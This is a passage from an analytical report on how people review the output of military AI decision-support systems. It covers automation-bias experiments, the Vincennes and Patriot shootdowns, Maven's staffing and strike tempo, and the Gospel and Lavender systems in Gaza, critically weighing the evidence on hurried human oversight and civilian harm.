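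The circles made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students who received a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). They also took no longer to answer when the recommendation was wrong, which suggests that many did not notice the conflict.

The experiment was small, with one decision on paper in each condition, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test doesn't establish cause and effect. Choosing a missile may simply be harder when the intelligence contradicts the algorithm, whether or not the circles are shown. A cleaner comparison would give the same problem to people without the aid. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment of this kind by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had the computer's advice did better than those without it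 when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong.

Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype should find every missile able to reach the target but not rank them. Maven does rank weapons for its users. Its ranking may be much better than the one the students saw, but it can't account for facts that nobody has entered.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

Experiments with military personnel have produced different results. The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing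 to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when many civilians were likely to be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind the recommendation. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This finding is strong evidence against the assumption, common among lawyers and ethicists, that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence about whether they rely on the computer too much, because someone can trust a program less than a colleague and still trust it more than its accuracy justifies. If the software were right 60 percent of the time and officers followed it 80 percent of the time, they would be over-reliant even if they followed human analysts 90 percent of the time. A difference in approval rates also doesn't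 show which group judged the strikes better. Extra caution about an unfamiliar system, especially when many civilians might die, could be good calibration rather than aversion to machines. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Dobos and colleagues found that software labels made no detectable difference to people's decisions to shoot. They showed short films to 81 Australian officer cadets, who played the part of a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. A stranger appeared carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera, and the cadet either clicked to shoot or held fire. Some films had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. That explanation is plausible, although with 81 participants the study could have missed a modest effect.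 It suggests that advice will matter most when people can't check it themselves. An officer who reads that a building is a command post often can't see anything that would confirm or refute it, whereas a gunner can see whether a person is holding a camera.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in military AI. The officers read about a military technology that used AI in a large war. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varied nine features of the scenario at random to estimate their separate effects. These features included the technology's purpose, its precision, how far it acted by itself, how many civilians died and who regulated it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 when precision was at its maximum and 0.59 when it was moderate. The officers also trusted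 AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and their trust was higher when a human kept some control or when the technology was under international regulation.

These preferences are sensible, and they contradict the idea that officers admire AI uncritically. But the scenarios specified how precise the technology was and how many people it had killed, which an officer making a real decision doesn't know. Stated trust can also predict behaviour poorly. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid but still made errors by following it.

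### Cadets and civilians

The most direct comparison of soldiers with civilians uses a task that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed. Participants see a picture of an aircraft and have seven or ten seconds to decide whether it is friendly or hostile, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then receive advice from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, before keeping or changing their answer. Each person does five easier rounds and five harder ones, with no advice in some rounds.

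Horowitz and Kahn published the first results in 2024, from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and the cities of China and Russia. People changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Over-reliance on AI also varied with how much people knew about it, in a pattern Horowitz and Kahn compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident. Few participants were far beyond that stage, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

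For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature, and only those where the advice came from the AI.

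| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, modelled share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept first answer when advice was correct, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second pair of error rates is about twice the first because the denominators differ. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the advice was correct. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, which also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are the better measure of how often people follow a machine's wrong advice. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less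 than half as often as the public.

The figures in the last row count agreement with the AI as rejection of its advice, so they don't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups showed algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, which would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis has 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds, and the analysis has 1,592. The analysis must therefore include nearly all the rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. It counts those rounds as rejections because "rejected" means only that the person did not switch answers.

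The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, or 258 for the cadets. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, the advice matched them in about 199 of these rounds. Only about 30 of the 229 rejections that the researchers counted would then be real, or 6 percent of the rounds instead of 44. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure is probably higher because the timed rounds were harder than practice. The near-equal percentages also can't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the advice, because the two groups' first answers may have matched it at different rates.

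The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. They all attended one American institution, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. They were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a system they have been told is well tested. The cadets still showed less automation bias after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

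The cadets may also have been more stubborn rather than better calibrated. They changed their answers less often than the public whatever the source of the advice, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to them. Stubbornness was reasonable in this experiment because the advice was right only half the time on a choice between two options, which is no better than chance. With an accurate system, it would lead them to reject correct advice. The best evidence of calibration is that cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. It is sensible for an officer to give more weight to a well-tested adviser if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with how often the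 advice was right.

### Why better software gets less scrutiny

A more accurate aid may not lead to fewer errors, because people also change how they use it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that participants made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

In a hypothetical example, analysts review 1,000 labels from an old model that gets 200 of them wrong. Careful checking turns up a mistake in one label out of five, so they keep at it and catch 160, missing 40. A new model gets only 50 wrong. Even perfect checking would now find a mistake in just one label out of 20, and most checks feel like wasted time. The analysts become less careful and catch only ten mistakes, so they still miss 40, even though the new model makes far fewer. If they had checked as carefully as before, they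 would have missed only ten.

A sufficiently accurate model can still lead to fewer mistakes, even if nobody checks its labels. If a third model gets five labels wrong, five mistakes get through, fewer than in either earlier case. Accepting its labels without much thought may even be calibrated reliance, as it is for the pilot on the catapult. But this becomes a problem when conditions change, as with the snow in Ukraine. An analyst who had seen the labels prove nearly always right for a year would have been slow to suspect them there. Trust that matches a system's average accuracy may be far too high for a particular case.

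Commanders can also set procedures that require staff to act on the software's output without questioning it. Kahn and colleagues point out that the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from individual psychology. A survey of individual cadets can't detect this organisational cause.

### From aircraft silhouettes to combat

Survey experiments are good at isolating causes. Researchers choose at random which participants hear that an adviser is well tested, so a difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the description. The task is also cheap enough to run with thousands of people in several countries. But the percentages don't carry over to a headquarters, so they don't show that officers using Maven will accept 8 percent of its mistakes.

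One reason is that people in the aircraft task give their own answer before they see the advice, and the screen reminds them of that answer, so any anchoring favours their own judgement. Maven's users often see the label together with the image, or see only the label, so they may well accept more of the machine's mistakes than the cadets did. The task also can't measure errors of omission, because participants always have to judge the aircraft in front of them.

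Other differences could make real staff either more or less likely to accept advice than the survey participants were. Participants did ten rounds, with no feedback on the advice, in a survey that took cadets about 12 minutes. Staff who use a system for months can learn where it fails, or get used to clicking "accept". If there is time, they can also ask a colleague or request another image. Wrong answers in the survey hurt nobody. Higher stakes made the Israeli participants more reluctant to follow the software, but they too knew that no bomb would be dropped.

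Danger does not reliably make people more careful about evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988, under extreme stress, rejected correct information from their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

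## What did two air defence systems show about operators under pressure?

The official investigations give more support to the claim that US Army Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their system in 2003 than to the claim that the Vincennes crew disbelieved correct information from theirs. Writers on automation often make both claims.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a system whose radar and computers can track many aircraft at once. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighter jets. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

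Aegis had recorded the flight on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The two differed on almost everything that mattered:

| | Aegis tapes at missile launch | The ship's report later that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
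| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification code | Mode III only, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II as well, with a code the Navy linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The mistaken F-14 identification began with a misleading indicator. About three minutes into the flight, the sailor who supervised identification saw the Mode II code on it and announced a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but for almost 90 seconds the indicator stayed set to receive replies from the place where the airliner had been. Atmospheric conditions that morning were also carrying signals unusually far. After this announcement, another crew member tagged the airliner "F-14" on the ship's large screens, where a colleague's guess looked much like radar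 data.

The altitude error is harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting over an internal voice circuit that it was descending, although the petty officer's own console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused range with altitude, since the range was falling. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure an attack is coming unconsciously distort what they read to fit that expectation.

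The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The Department of Defense investigation ruled out a mix-up of tracks between the ships' data links. But its timeline shows an operator selecting track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. This would explain the 445 knots in the ship's report better than stress does. The 7,800 feet was instead the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Like the airline pilots in Mosier's simulator, several crew members sincerely remembered a cue that had not been there when they made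 the decision.

The four large displays in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, with no indication of whether it was rising or falling. Rogers could have checked the number at a glance, but he didn't normally use his readout because he thought his operators were better at reading it.

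Rogers also had little time. He decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a full turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment to the floor. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off until about ten. The aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with the climb and not listening to the distress frequency. The first report that it was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

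The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much that report mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. An operator had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, and Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat it as hostile until someone proved otherwise. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving. Fogarty cleared the crew of negligence, but wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

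### Was it algorithm aversion?

CSET describes the case as a bias against automation and states that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. But according to Crowe's review, Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and people still had to make that judgement. The system supplied an altitude, a speed and a code, from which a person could have worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner. The crew therefore had no advice from Aegis to reject, unlike the participants in the aircraft-recognition surveys.

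The best evidence for aversion comes from the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. This officer passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the readout on the console in front of him, and told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He clearly preferred people to data, but he attributed this to confidence in colleagues he had worked with and did not mention distrusting the computer. The crew had also too readily believed the instrument that showed the Mode II code before they overlooked another.

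David Carlson, the captain of a second American ship, USS Sides, came closer to automation bias. He could see the aircraft climbing and judged that it was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information than he did.

The crew's expectations probably explain more than either bias. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4th of July, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region every week. So in the crews' experience, the aircraft they challenged were nearly always military.

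### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. In the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission began descending towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

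The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes of the shootdown. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

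The British inquiry reported that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. On either figure, the crew had far less time than Rogers.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an essay by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how an attempt to prevent another mistake led to the second shootdown. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radio interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to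 prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed the system to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot. The launch had required a human action, and the officer took it without realising that he was approving an attack. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not stopping the interceptor in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight.

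When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. Its designers had borrowed that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a target. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 led the Army to change its guidance, and by 2002 automatic engagement was the official default. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Hawley adds that tests had already shown the software misclassifying targets, but nobody included this in the training. Crews learned to trust "the system without question".

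The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The identification transponders performed very badly, as they had in exercises before the war. Air defence systems shared too little information, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days its crews engaged only nine missiles, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage.

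These figures show the effect of thresholds and base rates in real combat. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on only about one in 20,000 flights, but American batteries fired on just 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of those were mistakes, or 18 percent.

### How the Army and the Navy organised the work

CSET compares the Army and the Navy to show how an organisation can build a bias into the use of much the same technology:

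| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of operating | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people, even when automatic modes are on |
| Identifying an aircraft | Crew confirms or accepts the software's classification | Several qualified sailors work on it |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment can fail, and stress on the crew's responsibility |

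CSET concludes that neither approach removes the risk. The comparison can't show which is safer, because it rests on three shootdowns and the services were doing different jobs. Some of the Navy evidence is also weak, because the training manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991 and doesn't show what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. The same manual's advice is to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if it hasn't given the correct identification reply and time is short, so a crew that follows it can distrust its equipment and still shoot down an airliner.

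Adding people to a decision helps only if they check separately. On the Vincennes, many people listened to the same crowded voice circuit and went with the loudest report. In 2006 the Army nevertheless tested a larger command post, similar to the combat centre on an Aegis ship, to replace decisions by two people in a van. Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 still occurred far too often in the test, and that the soldiers had not had enough training for it.

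### What carries over to machine learning

Patriot and Aegis followed rules that programmers wrote, but some of their problems can also occur in other kinds of software. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it handled ordinary cases well and unusual ones badly. Image-recognition models that failed on snow in Ukraine were brittle in the same way. Poor contact between developers and users can also cause accidents with any kind of software. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which Patriot tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on that long.

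*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Patriot's history supports only part of this. The all-or-nothing automatic mode was a design choice, but the Army made it the default years after the system entered service, and commanders changed how launchers worked with that mode during a war.

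Other lessons apply less well to trained models. After the Tornado was lost, investigators could read the criteria it had met and recommend narrower ones. A trained model has no such list. Its developers can retrain it on more examples, but they then have to test what else has changed. A label such as "militant" is also harder to check than an airliner's altitude.

Air defence differs from planned bombing mainly in how dangerous it is to wait. Rogers and the Patriot crews believed that a missile might hit them within a minute or so, which gave them a reason to act on doubtful information. An officer choosing which building to bomb tomorrow seldom has that reason.

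## How do speed, volume and smaller staffs change human review?

An officer who plans tomorrow's strikes isn't facing a missile that will land in a minute, but may still have only a minute for each target if the list is long enough. The average time for human review depends on three numbers:

time per target = (people on duty × hours worked) ÷ number of targets.

Software that finds more targets gives staff more to review. If a commander cuts staff because the software does some of their work, fewer people are left to review those targets. Either change reduces the attention each target gets, even if nobody trusts the machine any more than before. Military writers call the rate at which a force makes decisions and acts on them its tempo.

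### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known staffing figure comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps' work with Maven. Probasco reported that the corps' targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps chose the 2003 cell as its benchmark, and many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

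The corps achieved this in Scarlet Dragon, a series that began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War. Soldiers find possible targets, discard the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. They start with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later credited the finding to a joint analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They date the result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

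These accounts don't define "performance" or report how many targets each team got wrong. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by targeting efficiency, but a team can match another's speed and still make more mistakes.

The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The 20 people sat in the targeting cell, while the 2,000 include staff who supported the cell in 2003. The modern cell also has support staff, including the people at the NGA who run the image-recognition models and the engineers who adjust them. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that automation can leave military organisations with "unmanageable administrative complexity", and that they have had more coordination problems as they have come to depend on information systems. So some of the work of the 2,000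 has probably moved to other offices.

The 2003 staff also worked under different conditions, fighting a real enemy in a country full of civilians. Satellites and networks improved greatly over the next two decades, which would have reduced the number of staff needed even without AI. Planning air strikes is also significantly more complex than planning artillery and missile attacks, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, so a result from an Army corps may not apply to a bombing campaign. The exercises are good evidence that a small team can keep up the pace, but weak evidence that it would catch as many errors in a war.

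A smaller staff has fewer chances to notice an error. Suppose three people review a target file in turn, and each has a 50 percent chance of spotting that it is out of date. If they check independently, all three miss the error 12.5 percent of the time, while one person working alone would miss it 50 percent of the time. Better software could make up for this, but it would have to raise that person's chance of spotting the error to 87.5 percent to match the three reviewers. Real reviewers are rarely independent, as the crew of the Vincennes showed, so the benefit of extra staff is usually smaller than in this example.

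### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Defense One (2026), citing military fact sheets, reported that the targets included headquarters, air defences, missile sites and ships. By 6 April, the 38th day, the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day.

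It is harder to say how much of this pace was due to Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the first day's tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS calls the same day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The two figures can't both describe strikes per day unless American capacity shrank a great deal after 2003. The tenfold figure may describe how quickly staff process targets, since CSIS also cites an anonymous NGA official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Kane and Chaudhry also repeat a figure from Manson's book of 5,000 targets in a single day. This looks like a measure of capacity, as it is five times the number struck on the war's first day.

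The staffing figures from the exercises give a sense of what such volumes could mean for review:

| People on duty around the clock | Hours of work available per day | Average per target, 1,000 targets a day | Average per target, 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480 | 29 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48,000 | 48 hours | 141 hours |

The table is only an illustration, because it combines staff numbers from exercises and an earlier war with the number of targets in Iran. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 people to Iran, but the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets there. The 29 minutes also cover everyone's work on a target, so if three people have to look at each one, they get less than ten minutes apiece.

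More importantly, planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. An analyst may have spent weeks on the file for one air base before the 24 hours began. The first day may therefore have been less rushed than later ones, when staff also had to deal with targets that had moved or had just been found.

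Staff still need to check old target files before an attack, because something may have changed since an analyst wrote them, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab. When 1,000 targets come up for attack at once, staff have to do all these checks at about the same time. Dividing the available time by the number of targets is therefore a better guide to the length of this final check than to the length of the original analysis. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight of AI in the campaign "remains unclear".

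### Pressure to use the capacity

Army leaders want units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour with Maven. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. These decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so the goal isn't 1,000 strikes an hour, and many dismissals are easy. But while 72 seconds may be enough to compare a yellow box with the image behind it, it may not be enough to find out who lives near the target.

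Speeding up one step also makes the next one look slow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too, and they propose an AI-DSS to help with resupply. Once ammunition arrives on time, human review may be the slowest step. A long queue of detections, with gun crews waiting, puts pressure on reviewers to be less careful even if nobody orders them to be.

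Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use of Maven on classified networks grew by 89 percent from one month to the next during the Iran war, and that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said troops had an "insatiable appetite" for AI tools. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use had produced. More use could mean more checking as well as more target nominations, so we can't tell from the increase whether review became more or less thorough.

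### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed accounts of hurried review come from Israel's war in Gaza, where Israel used at least two decision support systems to nominate targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures that militants may be using. It produces dozens of these targets in a day, according to Common Dreams. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes a former intelligence officer who called Gospel "a mass assassination factory".

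Tech Brew reports that a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said one of its AI systems could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. The first figure is a daily rate and the second is an annual total. Sustained for a full year, the daily rate would produce more than 700 times as many targets, but a military that isn't at war has little reason to find 100 new ones every day.

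Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender, which marks people, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, who may move around and communicate like militants. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family.

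Most of what is known about Lavender comes from Abraham's (2024) +972 Magazine investigation, *‘Lavender’*, which is based on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune could not verify their accounts. They said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why someone was on them or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp" (Longreads, *Lavender*, 2024).

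At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check could catch cases in which the software had mistaken a woman for a militant, but it would pass any civilian man, including a male civil defence worker.

The officers put the error rate at about 10 percent. According to Abraham, the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have no such link. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on what the checkers counted as a link, and a lower threshold would probably increase the share of mistakes. The error rate also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on correctly identified targets. Abraham reported that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike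 on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the data is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people whom soldiers could attack.

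The military's statement that humans make the final decision is compatible with the six officers' account of review, since a human can make that decision in 20 seconds. The two accounts do conflict on whether Lavender's output served as a target list, and outsiders can't settle this without the military's records. The officers' testimony deserves considerable weight because it is specific and they say they did the work themselves, but six people may not represent every unit or every month of the war.

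### The commanders' rules

Later reporting put more of the responsibility on orders from above. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) and New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to order strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. They also found that the military used flawed methods to find targets and estimate civilian risk, and routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes.

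According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the Israeli military said that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods. It also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians.

The timing supports the view that the software didn't cause the change in rules. The order came within hours of the attack, while Abraham's sources said the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks later. Commanders also chose how much review to require, and could have used the same scores while requiring an hour of review for each name.

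But rules and software can multiply each other's effects. Expected civilian deaths are roughly the number of strikes times the average number of civilians killed in each. The order let that average rise. Lavender and Gospel could raise the number of strikes, because permission to bomb low-ranking militants at home leads to few strikes if analysts can find only a few of them. Abraham's sources also said that superiors kept pressing them for more targets. Far fewer civilians might have died if the same systems had been used under stricter rules, and the bombing might have run short of targets if the rules had been the same but nomination slower. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former naval intelligence officer, argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, and Gaza fits that argument well.

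### Does the saved time go into checking?

Supporters of these systems argue that speed can protect civilians. An analyst who no longer has to collect records from separate terminals has more time to study them. A quicker process also leaves less time for civilians to enter a building between the last check and the strike. Stanley wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes, with the machine processing the data and the human considering context and legal intent. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour.

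This argument is sound, but it depends on what commanders do with the time saved. By Cukor's estimate of how staff once divided their time, a target that took 100 minutes would have needed 97 for gathering data and three for analysis. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes and the number of targets and staff stays the same, an analyst can spend 93 minutes on analysis. With the same software, an analyst who still spends three minutes on analysis finishes each target in ten minutes and can process ten times as many.

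Kahn qualifies the claim that AI lets people spend more time on demanding work with the phrase "in a perfect world". Published figures suggest that armed forces have used much of the time saved for other purposes. The XVIII Airborne Corps matched an earlier performance with about 1 percent of the staff, and the officers in Abraham's account of Gaza approved more names. Some analysts in both cases may also have checked more carefully. To find out, outsiders would need to know how long staff spent reviewing each target before and after they got the software, and neither military has published this.

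The ICRC accepts that decision support systems can help commanders reduce harm to civilians. It also warns that a faster tempo can leave people too little time for the judgements the law requires, and it wants commanders to be ready to slow down. The RUSI researchers similarly worry that the technology could end up driving human decisions instead of supporting them, because software has become much faster but people may still deliberate at the same speed.

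Some judgements also gain little from faster data. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force. Software can supply facts about these risks, but no fixed rule can settle whether to accept them. Summers concludes that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and should redesign it before they fully integrate these systems. This assumes they need machine speed, which is more plausible when the target is a mobile launcher than when it is a headquarters that has stood in the same place for years.

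### Skills that fade

Smaller staffs may also leave people less able to check the software's output in later years. An analyst who has searched thousands of images by hand learns what a launcher looks like in rain or under a camouflage net. A newcomer who mainly accepts or rejects objects the software has marked gets less practice at finding what it missed. A headquarters that has cut its staff from 2,000 to 20 also has fewer junior posts where future senior officers can learn the work.

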